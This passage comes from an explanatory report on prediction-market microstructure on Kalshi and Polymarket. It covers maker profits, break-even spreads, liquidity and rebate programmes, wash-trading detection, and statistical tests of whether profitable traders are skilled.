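| Buy NO when YES costs up to 10 cents, 30–48 hours ahead | 11,924 | 97.8% | −0.23% |
| Buy NO when YES costs 75–95 cents, 1–12 hours ahead | 184 | 20.7% | +50.7% |

The comparison shows that win rate is a poor guide to profit, since the rule that won nearly every trade lost money while the one that lost about four trades in five made a large profit. The 50.7% is not a dependable estimate, though, because its confidence interval runs from about 2% to 103% and the calculation ignores the spread and the number of contracts on offer.

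Average profit is a better measure, but it takes a long time to become informative. Kalshi makers earned 2.6% on contracts at 50 cents or more, but their returns had a standard deviation of 33%. At those figures, a trader would need about 640 independent bets before the expected gain was twice its standard error. But the bets are often not independent. Someone who holds NO on ten related political longshots can lose several of those bets to the same surprise.

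## Market making on Kalshi and Polymarket

On Kalshi, the people who sell overpriced longshots are mostly makers, and they can acquire those positions without looking for them. A maker who posts an offer to buy and an offer to sell takes the other side of whatever trades others choose to make. Trading records show that makers profit at takers' expense, but much of the money comes from contracts they hold until settlement. It is therefore less obvious that they could do without a forecast than if they earned only the spread between their buying and selling prices.

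### Spread and inventory

A maker who bids $0.58 for YES and asks $0.62 earns the 4-cent spread only when both a seller and a buyer trade with them, and buyers and sellers don't arrive in equal numbers. If five people in a row each sell the maker 100 contracts, the maker holds 500 YES contracts, which traders call inventory. Those contracts cost $290, and the maker loses all of it if the event does not happen.

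The maker can reduce it by lowering both quotes, say to $0.56 and $0.60, which discourages sellers and attracts buyers. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) describes a method that Avellaneda and Stoikov published in 2008 for deciding how far to move the quotes. The maker calculates the price at which it would be indifferent to trading and quotes on either side of that price. The price falls with every YES contract the maker holds.

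Inventory is riskier for a market maker when the people selling to it know something it doesn't. Lejmi notes that some market-making simulations generate prices and orders separately. In these simulations, no one sells in anticipation of a price drop, so the maker's profit looks too high.

### The break-even quote

In 1985, the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed how wide a spread must be to cover losses to better-informed traders. *Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (Touzo, Marsili and Zagier, 2020) gives a simple version of their model for an asset that ends up worth either 1 or 0, like an event contract.

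In this version, a share *s* of takers already knows the outcome. They buy YES if the event will happen and sell it if not. All other takers buy or sell with equal probability. The maker knows *s* and the public probability *p*, but can't tell which takers are informed.

Suppose the public probability of an event is 50% and 10 of every 100 takers are informed. If the event is going to happen, all 10 buy, along with about 45 of the other 90, so there are 55 buyers and 45 sellers. If it isn't, those numbers are reversed. Since the two cases are equally likely beforehand, the probability of the event after someone buys is 55%.

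A maker who sells YES at price *a* collects *a* and pays out $1 if the event happens, so the average profit is *a* minus the event's probability. This makes the break-even ask $0.55 and, by the same reasoning, the break-even bid $0.45.

The maker's losses and gains balance. Out of every 50 buyers, an average of 5 know that YES will pay, and the maker loses 45 cents to each of them, or $2.25 in total. The other 45 pay 55 cents for a contract worth 50 cents on average, so the maker gains 5 cents from each, which also comes to $2.25.

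For any *p* and *s*, the break-even quotes are

ask = *p*(1 + *s*) / [*p*(1 + *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)]

bid = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 + *s*)]

| Share of takers who know the outcome | Bid and ask when *p* is 50% | Bid and ask when *p* is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.490 and $0.510 | $0.896 and $0.904 |
| 10% | $0.450 and $0.550 | $0.880 and $0.917 |
| 20% | $0.400 and $0.600 | $0.857 and $0.931 |

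The maker revises its quotes after every trade. In the 10% example, one purchase raises the maker's estimate from 50% to 55%, and the next quotes are $0.50 and about $0.60. If the next taker sells, the quotes return to $0.45 and $0.55. Over many trades, the quotes converge on the true outcome because informed takers keep trading in the same direction. The maker's prices eventually become very accurate forecasts, although the maker learns about the event only from the direction of trades.

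### Profit from a wider quote

With the public probability at 50%, suppose the maker places its quotes a distance *h* on either side of 50 cents. It gains *h* on average from each uninformed taker and loses 0.5 − *h* to each informed one. The average profit per contract is

(1 − *s*)*h* − *s*(0.5 − *h*) = *h* − *s*/2

With 10% of takers informed, the maker breaks even at 5 cents, loses 2 cents per contract at 3 cents, and earns 1 cent per contract at 6 cents. The table shows the 6-cent case for 100 takers arriving in typical proportions, assuming for simplicity that the maker keeps its quotes at $0.44 and $0.56.

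| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| YES contracts sold at $0.56 | 55, for $30.80 | 45, for $25.20 |
| YES contracts bought at $0.44 | 45, for $19.80 | 55, for $24.20 |
| Cash before settlement | +$11.00 | +$1.00 |
| Net inventory | 10 contracts sold | 10 contracts owned |
| Settlement of the inventory | −$10.00 | $0 |
| Profit | +$1.00 | +$1.00 |

Informed takers are on the winning side, so the maker's inventory is on the losing side whatever happens. The maker still makes a dollar, and it needs no opinion about the event beyond the public 50%. It does need to estimate how many takers are informed, which is a judgement about traders.

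Competition usually limits this profit, because another maker can offer a slightly better price and take the trade. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examined 6.4 million trades in 600 Polymarket markets. In the median market, maker trading was as spread out as if 32 accounts had shared it equally. In the most concentrated tenth of markets, the equivalent was about eight accounts or fewer.

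### Makers and takers on Kalshi

Becker (2025), in *Microstructure of Wealth Transfer in Prediction Markets*, examined 72.1 million Kalshi trades and found that takers lost an average of 1.12% while makers gained 1.12%. In Kalshi's early years, however, takers made money from makers.

The two percentages are equal and opposite, so they probably measure cents per dollar of payout. Returns on the amount staked would not normally match in this way, because the buyer of a longshot stakes far less than the person on the other side. This difference in stakes also explains how Bürgi and colleagues could find an average return of about −20% across both sides of Kalshi's trades.

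Makers may have improved since the early years. Kalshi now charges lower fees to professional firms that agree to quote both sides, and the trading firm Susquehanna was reportedly the first. Takers may also have become worse. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) found that on contracts about a single company or person, takers were on the losing side no more often than chance would imply until late 2024, but 10 to 18 percentage points more often by early 2026.

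The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* puts takers' net retail losses at $583.5 million from July 2021 to May 15, 2026. It describes ordinary users as betting largely against professionals. But "maker" and "taker" are the two sides of a trade, and the same person can be a maker in one trade and a taker in the next. Bartlett and O'Hara cite a Kalshi statement that large institutions account for only about 5% of matched bids and that more than 2,000 smaller makers supply the rest.

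Makers can also earn more than takers without knowing more about events. In the model that Bürgi and colleagues use, people choose their role according to how strongly they disagree with the price. Suppose the true chance is 57%. Someone who believes it is 70% buys at once for 60 cents and loses 3 cents on average before fees. Someone who believes it is 60% bids 55 cents and waits. If an uninformed seller accepts, this maker gains 2 cents on average, even though they also overestimated the chance. Part of the maker's gain is compensation for the risk that the order never fills.

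### Overbetting on YES

Bartlett and O'Hara provide the most detailed evidence on where makers' profits come from, based on 41.6 million Kalshi trades between July 2021 and March 2026. Kalshi's data show what the taker bought in each trade and how the contract settled, so Bartlett and O'Hara could calculate the maker's profit, assuming the maker held the position until settlement.

The study compared single-name contracts with broad-based ones. Single-name contracts concern one company or person, such as whether a chief executive will leave, and a few people may already know the answer. Broad-based contracts concern things like inflation, stock indexes and the price of Bitcoin, where inside knowledge is much rarer.

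Makers faced more informed trading on single-name contracts. A given amount of one-sided trading moved prices more there, and the price changes tended to last. Trading on the side that eventually won moved single-name prices about 15 times as much as trading on the side that lost. Insiders would produce this pattern, but they are not the only possible cause. Weather contracts, where nobody has inside information, show a fourfold difference, which could come from people reacting quickly to public thermometer readings.

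Takers paid about 3 cents more than the midpoint on average. At a price of 50 cents, this alone covers the maker's losses only if no more than 6% of takers know the outcome. Yet makers earned 1.91 cents per single-name contract and 0.82 cents per broad-based one.

Bartlett and O'Hara attribute the difference to people who overbet on YES. The typical single-name market traded 4.5 percentage points above the rate at which such contracts settled YES. Contracts priced at 40 to 49 cents settled YES 37% of the time. This is broader than the bias towards longshots, because YES was too expensive at every price level. On broad-based contracts, the average gap was 0.2 points.

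The table divides makers' profits on single-name contracts by what the taker bought and how the market settled.

| | Market settled NO | Market settled YES | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taker bought YES | +$18.22 million | −$8.31 million | +$9.91 million |
| Taker bought NO | −$11.97 million | +$6.65 million | −$5.32 million |
| All trades | +$6.25 million | −$1.66 million | +$4.58 million |

Makers lost money to people who bought NO, some of whom were presumably well informed, and earned almost twice that amount from people who bought YES.

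Makers can lose money to some takers in a market and still profit overall, as they did in one on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. Bezos's stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and members of the fraternity reportedly bought NO. Makers lost money to the early NO buyers, but other takers kept buying YES, for a total of 518,000 contracts at an average of 19 cents, and makers finished $29,274 ahead.

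But makers lost $85,407 during a Netflix earnings interview, when traders were betting on whether the company would say "Warner Bros". An executive said "Warner Brothers" about three minutes in, and YES rose to around 90 cents. Kalshi's rules required the exact phrase, so takers who had read them bought NO over the next 40 minutes. Their advantage came from a better reading of public rules, not from private information.

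Makers' net profit on single-name contracts depends heavily on a few markets. They earned $1.18 million from one market on whether the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend the Super Bowl. That is about a quarter of their net profit from nearly 15,000 markets, while the median market earned them $4.48. The evidence that YES was overpriced is firmer than the profit figure because it weights each of 6,386 markets equally.

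Overbetting on YES is also a weaker explanation for the $32.2 million that makers earned on broad-based contracts, where prices were nearly accurate. Ordinary spreads may account for more of that. The study's main analysis excludes sports and politics. The study also leaves out fees, which from April 2025 cost makers up to 0.44 cents each on some contracts. Those fees would not eliminate the average profit in either group, but they could take about half of the 0.82 cents.

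### Why the overpricing survives

More uninformed YES buyers should, if anything, lower the break-even ask. If 60% of uninformed takers buy YES instead of 50%, each YES purchase carries less information, and the ask in the earlier example falls from $0.55 to about $0.54. Competing makers should have undercut one another until the overpricing disappeared.

Bartlett and O'Hara argue that risk keeps market makers from selling only YES. A trader who did so on single-name contracts would have made $9.91 million, more than twice what makers earned by trading both sides. But the trader's results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and every market in the worst fifth settled YES. Makers who also bid for YES bought some contracts cheaply that paid off in those markets, offsetting part of their losses. Trading both sides earned about 50% more per unit of variation.

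Makers can also watch for signs of informed trading without knowing what the information is. Bartlett and O'Hara divided trading at prices between 30 and 70 cents into blocks of $500. On single-name contracts, makers normally earned $36–46 per block, but they lost $12 on average when recent trading had been in the most one-sided fifth. Broad-based contracts showed no such pattern. On a Bitcoin contract, for example, a burst of buying often just follows a move in Bitcoin's price, which can reverse before settlement.

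Dai and colleagues found that makers on Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts sharply reduce the quantity they offer as the close approaches if the result is still in doubt. The makers seem to be responding to a different danger, which is that a small move in Bitcoin could then decide whether a contract pays a dollar or nothing.

### Profit that arrives at settlement

Zang and colleagues found that persistent makers in these Bitcoin contracts, those who quoted across many markets, earned 91.4% of their profits from positions they still held at settlement. The other 8.6% came from buying and selling before settlement.

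Zang and colleagues' sample contains 738,393 trades worth $10.38 million, from 275 markets over about 24 hours. The $45,300 profit is the total for 407 persistent makers. They put another 44 accounts that behaved similarly in a separate group because those accounts consistently lost money. Including them reduces the total to $29,000. Leaving them out makes market making look more profitable than it was, and one day is too short to rule out that the other 407 were lucky.

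Other evidence suggests that makers normally hold their positions until settlement. Bartlett and O'Hara studied a much larger set of Polymarket records and found that the median maker held its entire position to settlement. Across 97,766 markets on crypto prices in early 2026, makers carried 95% of their volume to settlement. They still carried 82% in the markets where buying and selling were most balanced, which is where they could most easily have closed their positions.

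However, the timing of a profit doesn't show whether it came from the spread or from a one-sided bet. A maker who has bought YES and NO for a combined 96 cents has already earned a 4-cent spread, but if the maker holds both until the five minutes end, all 4 cents are paid at settlement. The 91.4% could therefore include many such pairs, along with profits from one-sided bets.

Zang and colleagues have evidence that one-sided positions mattered to makers' profits. Most of the profit came from buying contracts above 50 cents, including $52,400 from those priced between 50 and 80 cents. The side on which makers held more contracts won 56.8% of the time, but that rate is hard to interpret without the prices they paid.

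They also report that contracts priced around 29 cents won only about 7% of the time in markets whose prices mostly moved in one direction, but 37% of the time in markets whose prices kept reversing. They take this as a sign that the crowd's mistakes change with market conditions. But they classified each market by its price path over the whole five minutes, including what happened after a trade, so a cheap contract will naturally do badly in a market that turns out to have kept moving against it. A maker could profit from the pattern only by recognising the type of market in advance.

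### Cheap contracts or better forecasts

Makers who profit at settlement may be holding contracts that the crowd has underpriced, or they may forecast better than takers. On Kalshi's single-name contracts, the evidence favours underpricing. If makers were generally better forecasters, they would be expected to profit from takers on both sides, but they lost $5.32 million to takers who bought NO. Their profit came from takers' tendency to overpay for YES, which anyone can find in public records.

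Makers may still need judgement. The $9.91 million from selling YES came from trades at prices they chose. If some of them lowered their bids after reading Netflix's rules, or withdrew when the fraternity started buying, their skill contributed to the total. A fairer test would compare makers' profits with those of a program that quoted around the last price in every market and ignored the question.

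The two explanations are harder to separate on five-minute Bitcoin contracts, where a maker, like the fast traders, can estimate probabilities better than other people just by applying a formula to Bitcoin's public price. Zang and colleagues describe makers' positions as "informed rather than random" in one passage and attribute the profit to other traders overpaying in another. Both descriptions can be true of a maker who uses only public information.

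Even so, a simple quoting rule does not guarantee a profit. Lejmi used reinforcement learning to train AI market makers on recorded order books from 417 of Polymarket's five-minute markets. The best design split the work between one agent that posted quotes and another that managed inventory. None of the designs showed a positive average profit on markets held back from training. Lejmi trained each design only once, however, so another training run might have produced a different result.

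Agents trained on real orders also tend to stop quoting, because they neither make nor lose money when they do nothing, while learning to quote means losing money to informed traders. Lejmi's agents used the order book and recent trading. A market maker with only that information learns of a jump in Bitcoin's price on Binance after faster traders have already taken its offers.

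## Payments for posting orders and for volume

Lejmi's agents gave up nothing when they stopped quoting, but real market makers often give up payments that exchanges offer for keeping orders in the book. These payments, called liquidity rewards, are separate from trading gains, and a maker can collect them without making a trade.

### One day's reward on Polymarket

According to Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards*, each market in the programme has a daily pool of money, a minimum order size and a maximum distance from the midpoint. 0xinsider's *Liquidity rewards is now live* (2026), a release note from a data vendor, lists two examples from May 2026. A contract on a US–Iran peace deal paid makers $1,000 a day, and one on the fall of the Iranian regime paid $100. Both required orders of at least 200 contracts within 3.5 cents of the midpoint.

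An order earns

points = number of contracts × ((*v* − *s*) / *v*)²

where *s* is its distance from the midpoint and *v* is the maximum distance. Polymarket can also apply a multiplier during live games. Because of the square, an order halfway to the limit earns only a quarter of the points it would earn at the midpoint.

Polymarket adds up an account's points separately for bids to buy YES and offers to sell YES. The account then gets the lower total or a third of the higher one, whichever is greater. If the midpoint is below 10 cents or above 90, it gets only the lower total, so an account with orders on only one side earns nothing.

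At a random moment each minute, Polymarket calculates each account's share of all the points in the market. An account's average share over the day's 1,440 samples determines how much of the pool it receives.

In a market with a $100 daily pool, a 3.5-cent limit and a midpoint of 50 cents, a small account might bid for 200 YES contracts at $0.49 and offer 200 at $0.51 by bidding for NO at $0.49. The two orders tie up $196. Each is 1 cent from the midpoint and earns 200 × (2.5 / 3.5)² = 102 points. If the other makers have 5,000 points in total, the account receives 2% of the pool, or $2.00 for the day.

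| What the account does | Points | Reward for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes both sides, 1 cent from the midpoint | 102 | $2.00 |
| Quotes both sides, 2 cents from the midpoint | 37 | $0.73 |
| Only bids, 1 cent from the midpoint | 34 | $0.68 |
| Quotes both sides at 1 cent, but for only 12 hours | 102 | $1.00 |

Polymarket does not pay rewards below $1, so the second and third choices would earn nothing if the account had no other rewards.

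The account earns its $2.00 whether YES or NO wins. It doesn't need to estimate the probability itself, because it can take the midpoint from other people's orders.

The stricter rule at extreme prices makes it harder to collect rewards without risk. The contract on the Iranian regime traded at about 2.75 cents. A maker who bids for 200 YES contracts at 2 cents can lose only $4. A maker who also offers to sell 200 at 3.5 cents could lose $193 if the regime falls.

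Polymarket sometimes adds larger reward pools. In August 2026, when it began settling short crypto contracts on average prices, it offered makers in those contracts up to $1 million. Of this, $300,000 was for five-minute Bitcoin contracts, or about $9,700 a day if the money covered the whole month. By comparison, persistent makers earned $45,300 from trading these contracts on the one day Zang and colleagues studied.

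### Kalshi's version

Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* is open to most US members and offers $1 to $1,000 per market per day until January 1, 2027. Kalshi checks the order book once a second and measures each order's distance from a reference price instead of the midpoint. It finds the reference price by starting at the best bid and moving down until the standing orders add up to a fifth of a target size of 100 to 20,000 contracts.

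Kalshi gives full credit to orders at the reference price or better. It multiplies the credit for other orders by a discount factor once for each price step away from the reference price. With a factor of 0.5, an order for 200 contracts two steps away counts as 50 contracts. Kalshi then adds each maker's share of the YES side to their share of the NO side, so a maker who quotes only one side can still earn something.

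Kalshi pays nothing for any second in which either side of the order book is below the target size. In its example, a maker earns 20% of the total score in a market with a $100 pool. The maker receives $16 instead of $20 because 2,000 of the 10,000 one-second snapshots did not meet this requirement.

In a quiet market, even the smallest reward pool can exceed what makers earn from trading. Bartlett and O'Hara found that makers as a group earned $4.48 from trading in the median single-name market on Kalshi. A pool at the minimum of $1 a day would pay $5 over five days.

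### When rewards cover the losses

Rewards can make quoting profitable for someone who loses money on the trades. In the simple model of informed takers, a maker who quotes 1 cent from a fair price of 50 cents loses an average of 4 cents per contract if 10% of takers know the outcome. The small account's $2.00 reward covers that loss on 50 contracts a day. If only 4% of takers are informed, the average loss falls to 1 cent per contract and the reward covers 200 contracts a day.

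A single piece of news can cost the account weeks of rewards. Suppose a report cuts the value of YES from 50 cents to 20, and a fast trader sells the account 200 contracts at 49 cents before the account can cancel its bid. The account loses $58, or 29 days of rewards. It would roughly break even if this happened once a month and no other trades filled its orders.

Withdrawing both orders for an hour around scheduled news costs the small account only about 8 cents in rewards. If the other makers also withdraw and their points fall from 5,000 to 500, staying for the hour earns more, but still only 71 cents. On Kalshi it may earn nothing, because the remaining orders may not reach the target size. Rewards therefore give makers little reason to stay when other traders most need someone to trade with.

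Makers could also try to collect rewards on orders that nobody has time to accept. Polymarket delays takers' orders in live sport by one second, which would give makers time to post an offer and cancel it. To prevent this, Polymarket counts an order toward rewards during a game only after it has been open for as long as the delay.

### Rebates and terms for professional firms

Maker rebates, unlike liquidity rewards, require a trade. Until November 20, 2026, Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program* returned 15% to 25% of the taker fees in each market to its makers, in proportion to the fees their orders generated. A maker of any size who sold 1,000 election contracts at 50 cents generated a $10 fee and earned a $2.50 rebate.

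Under Polymarket's new tiers, the same trade generates a $12.50 fee. A maker in the fourth tier gets 15% of it, or $1.88, and one below the $200,000 volume threshold gets nothing under the standard terms. The change favours large makers over small ones, although fourth-tier makers also get less than the 25% that everyone used to receive on these contracts.

Kalshi has separate terms for professional firms. Under the terms it filed with the CFTC in 2024, participants in its market-maker programme had to quote both sides during specified hours, with a maximum spread and a minimum size, in return for "predetermined incentives". Trades between parts of the same firm did not qualify.

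The regulator has since warned exchanges against hidden or preferential arrangements, according to the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher's summary of the August advisory, *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (2026). The summary also says exchanges should not give only some traders perks such as faster market data, which can be worth more than a lower fee to anyone who trades against stale quotes.

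### Do the payments improve prices?

The exchanges argue that these payments benefit everyone. Polymarket expects rebates to bring tighter spreads, more reliable fills and smaller price moves when someone places a large order, and Kalshi makes a similar case for its liquidity programme. This is plausible, since a maker who earns $2.00 a day from rewards can afford to quote closer to the midpoint than one who earns only the spread.

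There is little evidence on the effects of liquidity incentives. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that they narrow the spread by about 0.4 cents, but it uses simulated data to test a measurement method, so the estimate is not evidence about real exchanges.

*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) uses real trades to study the effect of Polymarket's taker fees, which were introduced in crypto in January 2026, some sports in February and most other subjects in March. It estimates that the effective spread widened by about 0.8 cents. One likely reason is that the fees drove away casual traders and left makers facing a larger share of informed ones. Polymarket was already passing some of the fees to makers as rebates, which evidently did not prevent the widening. The paper cautions that its statistical precision is overstated and that its figures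 show only direction and rough size. The figures don't test liquidity rewards, which Polymarket pays separately. Comparing similar contracts with and without a reward pool would be more informative about those rewards.

### Payments for trading more

Exchanges also pay people simply for trading. Kalshi began a volume programme on September 15, 2025, scheduled to end on September 1, 2026. It divided a pool among traders according to their volume, up to half a cent per contract, and counted only contracts priced between 3 and 97 cents.

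At Kalshi's 0.07 rate, the taker fee is also less than half a cent per contract at prices of 7 cents or below, or 93 cents or above. A person with two accounts could therefore have profited by trading with themselves at those prices, if the pool was large enough to pay the maximum. Kalshi checks its customers' identities and watches for fake trading, which makes this harder in practice.

Polymarket's programme for takers, which started on May 28, 2026, is harder to exploit. Polymarket's *Taker Rebates* defines a trader's weighted volume as

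contracts × *p* × (1 − *p*) × category weight

Apart from the weight, this formula is the same as the one for the taker fee. A trader can't reach a higher tier cheaply by trading millions of contracts priced at a tenth of a cent, because weighted volume rises only as fast as the fees the trader pays.

In mid-November, the Gold tier returned 18% of fees and came with a one-time $250 bonus, while the Diamond tier returned 44%. A Diamond trader who bought crypto contracts from their own maker account would have recovered 64% of the fee, 44% from the tier and 20% from the maker rebate, and lost the other 36%.

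Other programmes limit which trades count, based on the counterparty. Polymarket US's *Incentive Programs* caps its weekly pool at $250,000 and counts trades with any one counterparty only up to 10% of a participant's total. Kalshi's *Combo Incentive Program*, which pays makers of parlays, does not count trades between two participants.

### Wash trading in hope of a token

On Polymarket's original exchange, traders had another reason to inflate their volume. Crypto companies often give early users free tokens in amounts based on their past activity, which is called an airdrop. Many users expected an airdrop from Polymarket, which confirmed in October 2025 that it was planning one. At that time it charged no trading fees and let people open any number of accounts without proving their identity.

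Wash trading is trading with oneself to create volume, and US law prohibits it. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, looked for it in all 67.7 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to October 12, 2025. In one example, two accounts passed the same 7,291 NO contracts back and forth 90 times in half an hour. That added about 656,000 contracts to the market's volume and left the pair's combined position unchanged.

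Ordinary market makers also buy and sell constantly, so the researchers looked at whom each account traded with. An account's initial score is the share of its volume in markets where it closed out its position. They then repeatedly replaced each score with

½ × initial score + ½ × average score of the account's counterparties

weighting the average by volume. If a market maker starts at 1 and its customers average 0.2, its score falls to 0.6. An account that trades only with others that also score 1 stays at 1. In each market, the researchers chose a cutoff between 0.8 and 0.99 that best separated a group trading mainly among themselves, and flagged trades in which both accounts scored above it. If no cutoff gave a clean separation, they flagged nothing.

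The method flagged 24.2% of all contracts traded. The weekly share peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose again to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, the flagged share was 45% in sports, 17% in elections, 12% in other politics and 3% in crypto.

These shares are measured in contracts, not dollars. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, accounts traded 326.5 million contracts for $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of the volume. Someone who wants to trade many contracts with little capital will choose ones that cost a fraction of a cent.

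There is no list of confirmed wash trades to check the results against, but blockchain records allow a partial test. The researchers found 1,028 accounts linked by direct transfers of money, which strongly suggests a common owner. The method flagged 99.9% of the trading within this group without using the transfer data. But it missed all the trading in another group of 1,816 accounts that kept some contracts instead of closing their positions, and it flagged nothing in the three largest markets on the 2024 presidential race. The drop in mid-2025 could therefore reflect better-disguised wash trading as well as less of it.

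### Estimates from 2026

Later estimates look much lower, partly because they measure different things. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applied the same method to markets that ask whether an event will happen by various deadlines, and flagged 13.8% of contracts. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* reports a median of 0.97% across 600 markets, but presents this as a lower bound because its detector finds only accounts that trade with themselves and pairs that quickly swap roles. A median can also hide wash trading concentrated in a few markets. Sirolly and colleagues found wash trading in fewer than 10% of markets, so by their method the median market had none.

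*Polymarket-v1 Database* found that its own indicator of wash trading fell by only 0.04 percentage points after the fees began. The indicator counts closed loops of up to five trades, and nobody has checked it against known cases of wash trading.

Fees make wash trading much more expensive at prices near 50 cents than at prices near zero or a dollar. At the 0.05 rate, trading a million contracts costs $12,500 in fees at 50 cents each, but only $50 at 0.1 cents or 99.9 cents. At 99.9 cents, those contracts add $999,000 to the exchange's dollar volume. Wash trading would therefore still be a cheap way to exploit an airdrop based on raw volume, but not one based on fees paid.

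### Volume without profit

Wash traders mostly lost a little money on the trades themselves. These are four of the groups Sirolly and colleagues identified:

| Group | Accounts | Contracts traded | Value | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lander" | 109,142 | 932.7 million | $79.9 million | −$64,160 |
| "TenChar" | 43,011 | 188.0 million | $1.0 million | −$9,873 |
| "MAY" | 200 | 116.5 million | $113.1 million | −$58 |
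| "Fantasy" | 514 | 109.2 million | $109.1 million | +$1,347 |

Wash-trading groups lose money partly because outsiders sometimes accept an order meant for another account in the group. The largest group paid about $69 per million contracts, which would be a small price for a valuable airdrop. Yash Kanoria, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading adds neither liquidity nor information, so unlike a standing order, it doesn't benefit other traders.

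It can also make individual accounts look like good forecasters. The average account in the "Fantasy" group gained or lost $17,134, although the group as a whole nearly broke even. In one case, two of its accounts each bought 33,970 contracts on opposite sides of a Mets–Yankees baseball game and held them until settlement. One made $14,947 and the other lost the same amount. The first account's record shows a large winning bet, but the pair together had nothing at stake in the game.

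## Which accounts earn the money on Polymarket

One account's record can mislead, because its owner may hold the opposite bet in another account. But Polymarket's trades are public, so researchers can add up every account's profits and test whether the winners are good at predicting events. So far, profit looks like a weak sign of forecasting skill. Researchers can trace only about 31% of all gains to market makers and to accounts that won too consistently for luck to be a likely explanation. Some of those consistent winners were probably fast traders or arbitrageurs.

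### A few thousand winners

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion, made from November 2022 to March 2026. Among users who made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits. In *Polymarket Users* (2026), the dataset behind the paper, a user's profit is cash plus the market value of any contracts the user still holds.

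The study covers about 2.4 million users, according to a blog summary with the same title, *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026). Sources disagree on how many of them made money. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (Silverman, Popper and Patino) reports that about 69% lost money, while *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), based on a discussion with three of the researchers, reports that about 40% made money. With either figure, the top 1% of winners is fewer than 10,000 accounts.

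Many news reports give a higher figure from an earlier version of the paper. For example, Edelstein (2026), in *Study: You Are Almost Certainly Not Making Money At Polymarket*, reports that the top 1% took 84.1%, based on 70 million trades up to October 2025. The later version covers only five more months but includes more than eight times as many trades.

Other figures sound more extreme partly because their percentages refer to different groups. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia and Sun, 2027) found that the top 1% of wallets, the blockchain accounts that traders use, took 89.2% of profits in 2026 up to October 17. That 1% is 15,412 of all 1.54 million wallets, which equals about 3% of the wallets that made money. The Wall Street Journal found that 0.1% of accounts took 67% of profits, according to Moneywise's *Two-thirds of all Polymarket profits go to just 0.1% of accounts*.

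Concentrated profits are not evidence of skill. Suppose 1,000 people each bet $10 on a coin toss, and ten others each bet $10,000. On average, 500 small bettors win a total of $5,000 and five large bettors win a total of $50,000. The top 1% of winners take 91% of the gains, even though no one could predict the toss.

The top 1% of accounts took the same share of Polymarket's profits on the 2026 midterms, about $23 million, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. The percentage doesn't show whether the real winners were skilled.

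### Limit orders and unlucky losers

Akey and colleagues found a clearer difference in how people traded. Successful traders posted standing offers, or limit orders, which tended to pay off well when the market settled, while unsuccessful traders used market orders to accept other people's offers. In the earlier version of the paper, a user who only posted offers was nearly 36 percentage points less likely to lose money than one who only accepted them, after adjustment for other differences.

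Not everyone can profit by switching to limit orders. Investments & Wealth Review reports that the biggest winners and the biggest losers both act as market makers. Someone who posts orders without following the news will sell to traders who follow it.

According to the blog summary, about a fifth of losing users would have made money if they had not paid the spread, which is the cost of accepting other people's offers. If prices are accurate, people who pick contracts at random break even on average before costs, and chance alone will put many of them slightly ahead. The spread then turns their small gains into losses. There would therefore be a large group of such users even if none of them could forecast, so the summary is too generous when it describes them as right about the outcome but let down by bad prices.

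The earlier version also compared contracts' final payouts with the prices traders had paid. For the top 2% of traders, the payout was 8 to 15 cents higher than the price, while for the worst traders it was about 15 cents lower. Edelstein concludes that the winners weren't merely lucky. But if the researchers ranked traders by profit, this pattern was bound to appear, even among people betting on coin tosses, because traders make money when their contracts pay more than they cost.

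### Reversing a trader's bets

A better test is to estimate how often a trader would have done as well by choosing sides at random. Roberto Gómez-Cram of London Business School and three colleagues ran such a test on 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, with $13.76 billion in trades between 2023 and 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes the method in detail.

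The researchers kept each account's events, prices, trade sizes and timing, but randomly decided whether to reverse its trades in each event. A reversed purchase became a sale at the same price. They reversed all of an account's trades in an event together, because buying "Trump wins" and selling "Harris wins" are the same bet. They repeated this 10,000 times per account and classed an account as skilled if fewer than 5% of the random versions did as well as the real one.

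Ten events give 1,024 possible combinations of reversed and unreversed trades, so the result is easy to work out for three imaginary traders.

| Results in ten events | Total profit | Combinations that do at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains $100 in nine, loses $100 in one | $800 | 11 (1.1%) | Skilled |
| Gains $5,000 in one, loses $100 in nine | $4,100 | 512 (50%) | Lucky |
| Gains $4 in each by buying complete sets | $40 | 1 (0.1%) | Skilled |

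The second trader made the most money but has the weakest evidence of skill, since every combination that keeps the $5,000 win does at least as well.

On the real data, the test sorted accounts as follows:

| Group | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% |
| Market makers | 0.1% |

Gómez-Cram and colleagues identified market makers separately, by how they posted orders. The market makers and the skilled winners together took a little over 30% of all gains, and the lucky winners took the other 69%.

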